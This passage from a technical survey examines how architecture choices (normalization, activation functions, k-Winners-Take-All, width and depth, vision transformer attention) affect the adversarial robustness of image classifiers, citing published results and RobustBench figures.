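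Even if residual networks resist direct attack better, this would not contradict Wu and colleagues. A direct attack succeeds if it raises the victim's own loss enough within the budget, while a transfer attack needs a direction found on the surrogate to raise another network's loss too. A surrogate can be hard to fool because its gradient is small, even though that gradient points in a direction that fools many other networks. FGSM and PGD with a maximum-norm budget use only the signs of the gradient's components, so the gradient's length doesn't affect the perturbation.

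### Batch normalization

During training, a batch normalization layer rescales each unit's value h using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that unit over the current batch of images:

h′ = a · (h − μ) / σ + b,

where a and b are learned. (A small constant keeps the denominator away from zero.) At test time the layer uses fixed values of μ and σ that it accumulated during training. Its Jacobian is then a diagonal matrix with entries a/σ, so it amplifies the gradient through any unit that varied little over the training images.

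At test time, batch normalization scales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts, so a programmer can merge these operations into the preceding convolution and delete the layer without changing any output. Any effect of batch normalization on robustness to test-time attacks must therefore come from its influence on the weights learned in training.

The experiments show a clear effect under ordinary training. In the table, robust accuracy means accuracy under PGD.

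| Study | Data and network | Budget | Clean, without | Clean, with | Robust, without | Robust, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues | SVHN, VGG-8 | about 4/255 | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| Galloway and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG-8 | about 2/255 | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| Galloway and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | about 2/255 | 94.6% | 95.9% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
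| Benz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1/255 | 92.2% | 95.6% | 49.3% | 36.4% |
| Benz and colleagues | ImageNet, VGG-16 | ℓ2, 0.25 | 71.6% | 73.4% | 15.6% | 6.0% |
| Benz and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 0.25 | 71.6% | 76.5% | 28.0% | 19.5% |

The maximum-norm budgets are well below the usual 8/255. At 8/255, networks with ordinary training usually fail almost completely, with or without batch normalization. The WRN-28-10 labelled "without" still has one batch normalization layer before its classifier. It uses Fixup, a way of choosing initial weights that lets residual networks train with little or no normalization.

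Galloway and colleagues chose VGG for most tests because its designers developed it without batch normalization layers, so it still works when they are removed. They repeated the training with several random seeds, trained for longer, gave the normalized networks a higher learning rate and compared different depths. The gap remained, at 40.3% against 28.5% for a 13-layer VGG. Deeper VGGs would train only with normalization, and none was as robust as the shallow networks without it.

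Gradient masking could also produce such a gap if the networks without normalization had less useful gradients. To test this, Galloway and colleagues transferred attacks between ImageNet VGGs. Adversarial images made on a normalized VGG-11 reduced an unnormalized one to 58.8% accuracy, while the reverse attack reduced the normalized network to 42.4%. They took this as confirmation of the gap, but the two attacks differ in both surrogate and victim. In their other results, images from the unnormalized VGG-11 fooled unnormalized VGGs of other depths more often than they fooled normalized ones, so similarity between surrogate and victim probably explains part of the result.

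The noise test by Benz and colleagues is better evidence against gradient masking, because adding random noise doesn't require computing a gradient. On CIFAR-10, the VGG-8 without normalization kept 79% accuracy on noisy images, while the one with normalization kept 73%. On ImageNet, they also found nearly the same gap with Carlini and Wagner's attack as with PGD.

### Why normalization has this effect

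*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) argues that batch normalization reduces robustness because an attack shifts the distribution of values inside the network, so the stored μ and σ, accumulated on clean images, no longer fit. This can't be the whole explanation, because Benz and colleagues found that layer, group and instance normalization also reduced robust accuracy, though these methods compute their statistics from each image separately and normally store none. An ImageNet ResNet-50 with layer normalization had much lower robust accuracy than one with no normalization (17.4% against 28.0%), and its clean accuracy was also slightly lower (71.1% against 71.6%). The loss of robustness is therefore not simply a side effect of higher clean accuracy.

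Benz and colleagues propose that normalization helps networks learn "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. They trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which only such patterns predicted the label. The network began to learn after about 25 passes through the data with batch normalization, but never did better than guessing without it. They also built images whose robust and non-robust features pointed to different classes. The normalized network's predictions first matched the robust features and later the non-robust ones, while the network without normalization never made this switch.

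If this account is right, the effect should disappear under adversarial training, which penalizes reliance on such patterns. Benz and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where batch normalization changed neither robust accuracy nor gradient stability when every training image was attacked. Batch normalization therefore matters for undefended networks but should matter little for the adversarially trained ones on RobustBench.

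Removing normalization also makes a network a better surrogate. With an iterated version of FGSM, adversarial images made with an unnormalized ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 72.1% of the time, compared with 34.2% for those made with the normalized version. Removing normalization thus made the ResNet-50 harder to attack directly but more useful for attacking other networks, the same combination that seemed puzzling for skip connections.

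Galloway and colleagues also tested whether larger inputs make networks more vulnerable. When MNIST digits were enlarged from 28 to 84 pixels a side, a dense network's accuracy under attacks with a budget of 0.1 fell from 66.7% to 47.6%. Adding a single batch normalization layer lowered accuracy by more than 40 percentage points at every size, to 22.9% at 28 pixels and 6.1% at 84. With a penalty on large weights and no normalization, accuracy under attack was 87.9% at both 56 and 84 pixels. This result is expected from the linear unit, because the penalty removes the excess initial weights that ordinary training leaves in place. They conclude that input dimension and vulnerability have no inherent connection, and these results support that conclusion for enlarged digits.

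### Clean and attacked images in one batch

Some researchers train on a mixture of clean and attacked images, as Goodfellow and colleagues did. This causes a problem with batch normalization, which normalizes both groups using the same mean and standard deviation. Suppose a unit's values have mean 0 on clean images and mean 2 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. An even mixture has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.41. After normalization, the clean values centre on −0.71 and the attacked values on 0.71, so neither group is standardized and the next layer has to handle two different distributions.

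In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale* (2020), Xie and Yuille argued that clean and attacked images behave like data from two domains. They gave each its own batch normalization statistics, which made the networks much more robust. Benz and colleagues stress that sharing statistics is a problem only when training includes clean images, which is consistent with their own finding that batch normalization does no harm when every training image is attacked. A comparison of two defended networks can therefore depend on the mix of clean and attacked images in their training batches, even if the architectures are identical.

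### Smooth activation functions

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero. If a unit's input is −0.01 and one attack step raises it to 0.05, the unit contributes nothing to the gradient computed before the step, even though it is active afterwards. SiLU, a smooth alternative, multiplies its input by a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Its slope changes only from 0.50 to 0.52 over the same step, so the gradient remains a good approximation.

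In adversarial training, poor gradients weaken the attacks the network trains against and make the weight updates less accurate. Xie, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) by keeping ReLU in the forward pass and using a smooth function's slope in the backward pass. This alone improved robustness, even though the network still used ordinary ReLU at test time.

Replacing ReLU with a smooth function in both the forward and backward passes helped more. On ImageNet, the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 rose from 33.0% to 42.3% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and clean accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points. The larger EfficientNet-L1 reached 58.6% robust and 82.2% clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues measured robustness with PGD, so a stronger attack would probably lower the robust accuracies. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the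 gain, though, because a smooth function also gives the attacker better gradients at test time.

The benefit seems to depend on adversarial training. Under ordinary training, Benz and colleagues saw no difference in gradient stability between ReLU and leaky ReLU, which scales negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero. SELU, which is curved for negative inputs, gave slightly more stable gradients but lower clean accuracy.

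Published tables often omit the activation function. RobustBench names it in just one of its 99 CIFAR-10 rows, a WRN-28-10 with a trainable version of SiLU and 61.55% robust accuracy. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* also used SiLU, but its entries are labelled only as WideResNets. Two models with the same label can therefore have different activation functions, and some of the progress that seems to come from better training may come from the activation function instead.

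### k-Winners-Take-All

A k-Winners-Take-All layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng proposed it as a defence in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020), with the stated aim of making the network's gradient useless to an attacker. The layer's output can jump when its input changes slightly, whereas a ReLU's output is continuous and only its slope jumps.

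Suppose two units have values 1.00 and 0.99, k is 1, so only the larger value is kept, and the next layer subtracts the second unit's output from the first. The result is 1.00. If a perturbation lowers the first value to 0.98, the second unit is kept instead and the result becomes −0.99. The result has changed by −1.99, but the gradient at the original input gives a change of only −0.02, because it is computed with the first unit kept. In a wide network, such switches happen at very small distances from almost any input, so the gradients PGD uses become invalid almost immediately as it moves. This is a case of gradient masking.

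RobustBench lists a DenseNet-121 with this activation at 79.28% clean accuracy and 18.50% under AutoAttack. One more run of the cross-entropy version of PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack's random search reduced the robust accuracy to 7.40%. Adding a further attack to AutoAttack usually lowered the robust accuracy of several well-trained WideResNets by less than 0.1 percentage points. A large drop from extra random search is a typical sign of masking.

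Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack for this defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They measured how the loss changed at many random points around the input and averaged the results, which gives the slope of a smoothed version of the loss. This average includes jumps that the ordinary gradient misses. The attack left an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 0.16% robust accuracy. The DenseNet is a different network, so the two figures are not a before-and-after comparison, but together they leave little reason to think the activation itself gives any protection.

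A similar pattern appears near the top of the current table. MeanSparse is an operator that can be inserted into an already trained network, where it replaces feature values close to their average with that average. It raised the accuracy of the top-ranked WRN-94-16 under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. When the attack was adapted using the backward-pass approximation of Athalye and colleagues, accuracy fell to 73.10%. In a second network, the operator raised accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack reduced it to 68.94%. Under the adapted attack, both modified networks scored below the listed accuracy of the original networks.

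## Width, depth and parameter count

The target networks usually used on CIFAR-10 differ far more in size than in their normalization layers or activation functions, and the largest has over 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. Extra parameters make adversarially trained networks more robust, with diminishing returns, but have almost no effect on the robustness of networks with ordinary training.

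### Size under ordinary training

Mądry and colleagues compared a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a version ten times as wide. After ordinary training, the narrow network had 0.8% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255, and the wide one had 3.5%. RobustBench lists a WRN-28-10 with ordinary training at 0.0% under AutoAttack. Su and colleagues found that an ImageNet model's family affected its robustness more than its size did.

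A better arrangement of the same parts might still protect an undefended network. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, looked for such an arrangement using an evolutionary search without adversarial training. Each of five runs tried 400 candidates, starting from NSGA-Net, a small convolutional network from an earlier automated search. The search scored candidates on clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM. Valentim and colleagues chose this weak attack because a stronger one would have reduced nearly every candidate's accuracy to zero, leaving the search nothing to select on.

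They then trained the best candidate and NSGA-Net ten times each. The table gives the averages. The rows with an attack include only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Training | Attack at 8/255 | NSGA-Net, 3.4 million parameters | NERO-Net, 26.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary | FGSM | 39.7% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary | PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 0.1% |
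| Adversarial | None | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack | 47.1% | 40.4% |

The search that produced NERO-Net improved resistance to FGSM but not to PGD. After adversarial training, NERO-Net did worse than the network the search started from, despite having eight times as many parameters. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network needed more data and its own training schedule. That may be part of the explanation, but poor training alone is hard to reconcile with the same adversarially trained NERO-Net being more robust than the starting network to ℓ2 attacks (71.0% versus 60.8%).

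### Narrow layers and concentrated weights

Two recent lines of work suggest that a network can be vulnerable because it has too little capacity for what it represents, or uses its capacity unevenly. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) studies layers that represent more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions in such a layer can't all be at right angles to each other, so changing one feature also changes the readings of others.

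Suppose four inputs measure the evidence for four classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A two-dimensional layer might store classes 1 and 3 as opposite directions on one axis and classes 2 and 4 as opposite directions on the other. The score for class 1 is then x₁ − x₃, and the score for class 2 is x₂ − x₄. With evidence (1, 0.8, 0, 0), class 1 scores 1 and class 2 scores 0.8, so the network predicts class 1. If an attacker raises x₃ to 0.3, the score for class 1 falls to 0.7 and the network predicts class 2, even though class 1 still has the most evidence. With four dimensions, each class could have its own axis, and this attack would fail.

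Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks on a task of this kind. When the layer was as wide as the number of classes, 1,000 attempts at each tested budget produced no adversarial example. With the width fixed, robust accuracy fell as they added classes. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with the direction predicted from the network's weights.

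Stevinson and colleagues tested image classifiers, mostly vision transformers, and found that the arrangement of the class directions predicts which other classes' scores an attack raises or lowers. This relationship is stronger when the last layer is narrow, but the tests don't show that a wider last layer would stop the attacks. A WRN-34-10 has 640 channels before its final layer and only ten classes, so a lack of width can't force the class directions to crowd together there, although earlier layers may hold many more features. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that interference is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

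A wide layer can also behave like a narrow one if training puts most of its weight into a few directions. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, call such a layer compressible, because deleting the rest of it would cause little loss. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how much it stretches its input along different directions, and their squares add up to the square of the matrix's overall size. A matrix of overall size 10 could have 100 singular values of 1, or four singular values of 5 and the rest zero. The second matrix can amplify an attacker's perturbation five times as much as the first if the attacker finds the right direction.

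Barsbey and colleagues proved an upper bound on a network's sensitivity that grows as its weights become more concentrated, either in a few singular values or in a few units. They then used penalties and low-rank layers to concentrate the weights of dense networks, ResNets and transformers. Robust accuracy fell each time, even with adversarial training. In dense networks, concentrating the weights also made it easier to find a single perturbation that fools the network on many images, whereas enlarging all the weights didn't. Parameter count doesn't measure this concentration, which is one reason it predicts robustness poorly.

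### Why robust fitting needs capacity

To classify a training image correctly under every allowed perturbation, a network has to give the correct label everywhere in a small box around the image. A simple decision boundary may separate the images but cut through many of these boxes, and a boundary that avoids all of them can be much more complicated.

Mądry and colleagues tested how network size affects robustness on MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Their smallest network had two convolutional layers, with two and four filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled the number of filters and hidden units. The smallest network classified clean digits well after ordinary training, but after PGD training it gave every digit the same class. The larger networks became both accurate and robust with PGD training.

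On CIFAR-10 the benefit of width was smaller. With PGD training, the network ten times as wide had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 79.4% and 43.7% for the narrow one, so most of the gain was in clean accuracy. Of the clean images each network classified correctly, the narrow network still classified about 55% correctly under attack and the wide one 52%.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a general lower limit on the number of parameters that smooth fitting needs. A function's Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in the input that caused it, so a small L means that no small perturbation can move the output far. For n training examples with d input values each, scaled to length about 1, and a model with p parameters, their theorem gives

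L ≳ √(nd / p),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Merely fitting n labels takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them with L near 1 takes about nd.

The theorem assumes that:

- the labels contain some noise, and the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise level allows without memorising;
- the inputs come from a distribution, or a mixture of not too many distributions, on which every smooth function is almost constant (the property called isoperimetry);
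- the model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters aren't astronomically large.

The proof uses the fact that a function with Lipschitz constant L typically varies by only about L/√d on such inputs. The chance that a function chosen in advance matches the noise in n labels is therefore roughly exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so one of them can be expected to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the bound that L is at least about √(nd/p).

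For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. That falls between the sizes of a WRN-34-10 and a WRN-70-16, but the match means little, because the theorem omits constant factors and real photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. A network also needs enough parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly, but having them doesn't guarantee smoothness, and large networks with ordinary training are far from smooth.

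### Matched sizes on RobustBench

Most entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table differ in both network and training. The most useful exceptions are four entries from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021), all trained with the same recipe and one million synthetic images. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of correctly classified images that remain correctly classified under attack.

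| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 83.53% | 56.66% | 68% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 87.33% | 60.73% | 70% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 88.54% | 64.20% | 73% |
| WRN-106-16 | 415 million | 88.50% | 64.58% | 73% |

(A PreActResNet applies normalization and the activation function before each convolution instead of after it.)

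Robust accuracy rises by about 2.4 percentage points per doubling of the parameter count in the first step, 1.2 in the second and 0.6 in the third. The difference in the third step is 38 test images between single training runs, so it could easily be chance. Unlike the wide network of Mądry and colleagues, the larger networks here also have a higher survival rate.

The size at which larger networks stop helping seems to depend on the amount of training data. Without additional images, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports a robust accuracy of 51.06% for a ResNet-18 and 58.04% for a WRN-34-10, but the gains nearly stop beyond that size. *LAS-AT* (2022), which also uses no additional images, reports 56.26% for a WRN-34-10 and only 57.61% for a WRN-70-16, which is almost six times as large. With additional data, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training*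 still reports a gain of three points between a WRN-28-10 and a WRN-70-16, from 62.76% to 65.87%. A larger network probably helps little when a smaller one can already fit all the attacked training images.

Training makes a larger difference than size in this table. The WRN-28-10 entries range from 0.0% for ordinary training to 67.73% for *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024), which used 20 million synthetic images. Because ordinary training provides no defence, a fairer baseline is the adversarially trained WRN-28-10 from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), at 54.92%. The gain from there is still 12.8 points, compared with 7.9 for increasing the parameter count from 11 million to 415 million under Rebuffi and colleagues' recipe. Even the 18-layer ResNet trained with 100 million synthetic images is more robust than any WRN-34-10 in the table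 trained without additional data.

### Where the parameters go

A WideResNet has three groups of blocks, called stages. Each stage after the first has half the resolution and twice as many channels as the one before it. Doubling both the input and output channels of a convolution quadruples its weights, so the last stage of a WRN-34-10 holds about three quarters of the parameters, even though all three stages have five blocks.

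In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the number of blocks in each of a network's three stages between one and nine, and adversarially trained the 125 resulting networks. Parameter count predicted robustness poorly. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than others with over 80 million, and networks of about 20 million differed in robustness by up to six points. The most robust network had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages and half the parameters of the standard network, which ranked 45th. The top five all had only one or three blocks in the last stage.

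Making the last stage narrower worked as well as making it shallower. With its width factor cut from 10 to 4, the network had 17 million parameters and 55.0% accuracy under PGD. They then scaled the width of this design up and down:

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| 4.3 million | 84.3% | 54.1% |
| 17.1 million | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| 38.3 million | 87.7% | 55.3% |
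| 68.1 million | 88.1% | 55.4% |

A network with no last stage scored two points lower than the standard network, so the stage can be too small as well as too large. This doesn't conflict with the work on narrow layers, because a last stage with a width factor of 4 still has 256 channels for ten classes. Choosing the best of 125 networks by test-set score exaggerates its advantage, but the same change also helped VGGs and DenseNets, usually by about a point or less under AutoAttack.

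Huang, Wang and colleagues explain their result by a trade-off between capacity and smoothness. They prove that a dense network with random Gaussian weights has an expected Lipschitz constant of at most

∏ⱼ (√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) · σⱼ,

where hⱼ is the width of layer j and σⱼ the standard deviation of its weights. The bound grows with width if σⱼ stays fixed. With the usual initial weights for ReLU networks, however, σⱼ is √(2/hⱼ₋₁), so for layers of equal width each factor is 2√2 at any width. The bound still grows with depth, though a growing upper bound doesn't prove that the true constant grows. The better evidence is their measurement on trained networks, where shrinking the last stage made the output change less under attack.

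Boxi Wu and colleagues found in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) that, with unchanged training settings, wider networks classified more clean images correctly but changed their answers more often under attack. This matches the survival rates in Mądry and colleagues' experiment. For wider networks, they recommend raising the TRADES setting that controls how heavily training penalises unstable answers. Researchers who tune this setting on a small network and reuse it on a large one may therefore underestimate how much size can improve robustness.

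Theory gives no simple rule either. In *Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhu and colleagues (2022) proved that extra width harms robustness when a network has few parameters relative to its data and helps when it has many. They also found that extra depth can help or harm, depending on how the weights are initialized. Zhu and colleagues studied the average effect of a perturbation, whereas Wu and colleagues studied the worst nearby perturbation, so their results on width don't directly contradict each other.

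Huang, Lu and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of these designs in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022). They adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks and used the results to design a family called RobustResNets. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, for networks trained with the same version of TRADES and no additional data. WRN-34-R is the 68-million-parameter design from the 2021 study.

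| Network | Parameters | Operations per image | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 5.2 billion | 84.6% | 51.7% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 5.1 billion | 85.5% | 54.4% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0 million | 10.8 billion | 85.8% | 55.5% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 18.6 billion | 85.2% | 52.6% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 million | 19.1 billion | 85.8% | 53.2% |
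| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 38.8 billion | 85.5% | 52.8% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 39.4 billion | 87.1% | 56.3% |

Making a standard WideResNet seven times as large raised its robust accuracy by only 1.1 points. The smallest RobustResNet had higher robust accuracy than the largest WideResNet, with a fourteenth as many parameters. The table also qualifies the 2021 result. WRN-34-R has about as many parameters as WRN-34-12 but needs twice the computation, because it puts more channels in the early, high-resolution stages. Its advantage over WRN-46-14, which needs about the same computation, is only 0.6 points.

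RobustResNets are deeper and narrower than WideResNets that use the same amount of computation, with about seven blocks for every three units of total width factor, and they have fewer blocks and channels in the last stage. They also use a different block. In networks of WRN-70-16 size, changing only the block raised accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack from 54.5% to 57.8%. The largest part of this gain came from splitting each convolution into several smaller ones that feed into one another. One common addition, a unit that rescales each channel according to the image, usually improves networks with ordinary training, but it lowered robustness here until a skip connection was added around it.

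The benefit of changing the architecture depends on how the network was trained. Switching from a WRN-28-10 to a RobustResNet-A1 raised accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's attack by 5.1 points under plain PGD training, but by only 2.6 under TRADES. TRADES was clearly the better defence for the WRN-28-10 (53.2% accuracy versus 51.0%), while plain PGD training was slightly better for the RobustResNet-A1 (56.1% versus 55.7%). Comparing the two defences on only one of these networks could therefore favour either defence, depending on the network chosen.

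### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how the benefits of size and data combine. They adversarially trained eight WideResNets, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. For perfect synthetic images, they modelled the loss as

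L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and E the loss that remains when both are unlimited. They fitted the other constants to their results, and added terms for images of lower quality.

With good synthetic images, the best use of extra computation is to increase the number of parameters and the number of training images at nearly the same rate. Ten times the computation calls for about three times as many parameters and slightly more than three times as many images. Earlier record holders used networks that were too large for their data. A WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, almost a point more than the previous record holder, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters trained with the same computation. A WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million images reached 73.71%, which was still the highest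 in RobustBench's April 2026 table.

The fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the 2024 generation. Their experiments used somewhat more than 10²² operations in total, so the estimate extrapolates nearly eight orders of magnitude from a single family of networks. It could be far off, but it would have to be too high by an enormous factor for scaling alone to be practical.

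They also looked for the cause of the plateau by having three members of the research team label the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. The three got about 64% of them right. If people would also label the other 7,371 images correctly, human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced a clear picture of something else. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

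Three participants from the same team are too few to establish a human limit of 90%, and the match between that figure and the fitted curve may be partly luck. But the invalid images are still a problem for the benchmark at 8/255. The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that the true class stays the same anywhere within the perturbation budget, and for some of these small images it evidently doesn't. A network that labels such an image by what it now shows loses robust accuracy, even though most people would give the same label.

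## Vision transformers

A WideResNet combines neighbouring pixels first and distant ones only in later layers. In a vision transformer (ViT), distant parts of the image can affect each other from the first layer. This gives an attacker who controls a small region a new way to attack the model, but researchers disagree about whether it makes transformers easier or harder to fool overall.

### Patches and attention

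A ViT cuts an image of H × W pixels into HW/p² square patches, each p pixels wide. With the usual p = 16, a 224 × 224 image gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each. The network multiplies each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) describes the cutting step as a convolution whose stride equals its filter width, so the patches don't overlap.

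An attention layer then mixes the tokens. It uses three learned matrices to compute a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from each token. The output for patch i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

and d is the length of the queries and keys. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The weights Aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1 for each i. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, side by side. A skip connection adds the result to the layer's input, and a small dense network then processes each token separately.

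A convolution applies the same weights to every image, whereas attention weights depend on the image, so an attacker can change them. Suppose all 196 patches start with equal attention weights of about 0.5%. If the attacker alters one patch so that its score qᵢ·kⱼ/√d rises by 5 for every query, its weight becomes 43%. If the score rises by 10, its weight becomes 99%. The attacker also controls that patch's value vector, which would then provide nearly all of what the attention layer adds at every position. The skip connections still carry the other patches' content forward, so dominating one layer's attention may not determine the model's prediction.

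### Sensitivity without a global bound

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. In the simplest case, each of N tokens is a single number and Aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(a·xᵢxⱼ) for some constant a. A token with xᵢ = 0 gives all tokens equal weight, so its output is their mean. The slope of that output with respect to xᵢ is

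a · Var(x) + 1/N,

where Var(x) is the variance of the tokens. With a = 1, the slope is 1 for the tokens 0, 1 and −1, but 67 for 0, 10 and −10. It grows without limit as the tokens spread apart. A dense or convolutional layer can never stretch a change by more than the largest singular value of its weight matrix, whatever the input.

The result makes robustness harder to prove but does not give the attacker a method. For a dense or convolutional network, a defender can multiply the layers' bounds to get a guarantee, usually a loose one, for the whole network. With dot-product attention, the defender must first limit the range of the inputs. Kim and colleagues point out that any such limit restores a finite Lipschitz constant, and pixel values in real images are already limited. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) showed that for n tokens in a bounded region, the constant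 grows at most in proportion to √n, which is 14 for 196 patches, and that attention can come close to this bound at reasonable sequence lengths. The bound describes the worst case over all allowed inputs, so it can't show whether a trained ViT is easier to fool on photographs than a ResNet.

### An attack on single patches

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that exploits attention directly. The attack changes the pixels of a single patch, with no limit on the size of the change. It selects the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, summed over all heads and queries. It then adjusts the patch's pixels over 250 gradient steps to increase both the classification loss and the attention that the patch receives. If the two aims conflict, it removes the part of the attention gradient that would lower the classification loss.

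Fu and colleagues compared ResNets with DeiTs, which are ViTs trained on ImageNet alone with heavy data augmentation (random distortions and mixtures of the training pictures). Since a ResNet has no attention weights, they chose which patch to attack by the average size of the input gradient. Even without the attention term in the loss, changing one patch left DeiT-S with 6.25% accuracy on 2,500 ImageNet pictures, and ResNet-50, which has a similar number of parameters, with 24.00%.

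Choosing the patch by attention helped only a little, since a randomly chosen patch already reduced DeiT-S to 7.41% accuracy. The difference between the families also depends on model size. Without the attention term, the larger DeiT-B kept 22.12% accuracy, close to ResNet-152's 22.64%. Adding the term reduced DeiT-B to 18.95%.

Two variants of the attack limit how far each pixel may change, or spread the same number of changed pixels over the whole picture:

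| Allowed change | Accuracy of DeiT-S | Accuracy of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, up to 8/255 per pixel | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One patch, up to 32/255 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| One patch, up to 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| One patch, no limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| 0.5% of all pixels, within one patch | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 0.5% of all pixels, anywhere | 3.6% | 0.2% |

DeiT-S is weaker than the ResNet only when the changes are both large and concentrated. This fits the exponential in the attention formula, because a small change in a patch's score barely affects its weight, while a large increase can give that patch most of the total weight. The attack is also well suited to transformers, since the altered square coincides exactly with one of DeiT's patches, whose boundaries have no special role in a ResNet.

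Adversarial training reduced the difference but did not reverse it. After training at a budget of 4/255, the small DeiT-Ti kept 22.5% accuracy with one altered patch and ResNet-18 kept 23.5%. With two altered patches, DeiT-Ti kept 6.3% and ResNet-18 kept 11.6%.

### The dispute over undefended transformers

Early studies found transformers more robust than convolutional networks to attacks that can change the whole image. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reported this for several norms. Shao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a maximum-norm budget of 0.001, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. ViT-S/16 (16 is the patch width) kept 48.1% accuracy, while none of the convolutional networks kept more than 21.6%. At a budget of 0.01, every network scored close to zero.

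A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so saving the attacked picture would round the perturbation away. The result therefore concerns how the networks behave very close to an image, and matters little for practical attacks.

Shao and colleagues attribute the advantage to ViTs relying less on fine detail. They filtered PGD perturbations with a budget of 0.01 to keep only high or only low frequencies. Against the high-frequency perturbations, ViT-B/16 kept 33.4% accuracy and a ResNet-50 variant kept 3.3%. The ResNet was slightly more accurate against the low-frequency ones, at 59.0% compared with 55.8%. This agrees with the evidence that small shared filters make convolutional networks sensitive to high frequencies. Giving ViT-B/16 features from a ResNet-50 instead of raw patches raised its clean accuracy from 75.7%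 to 84.0% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.8% to 27.7%.

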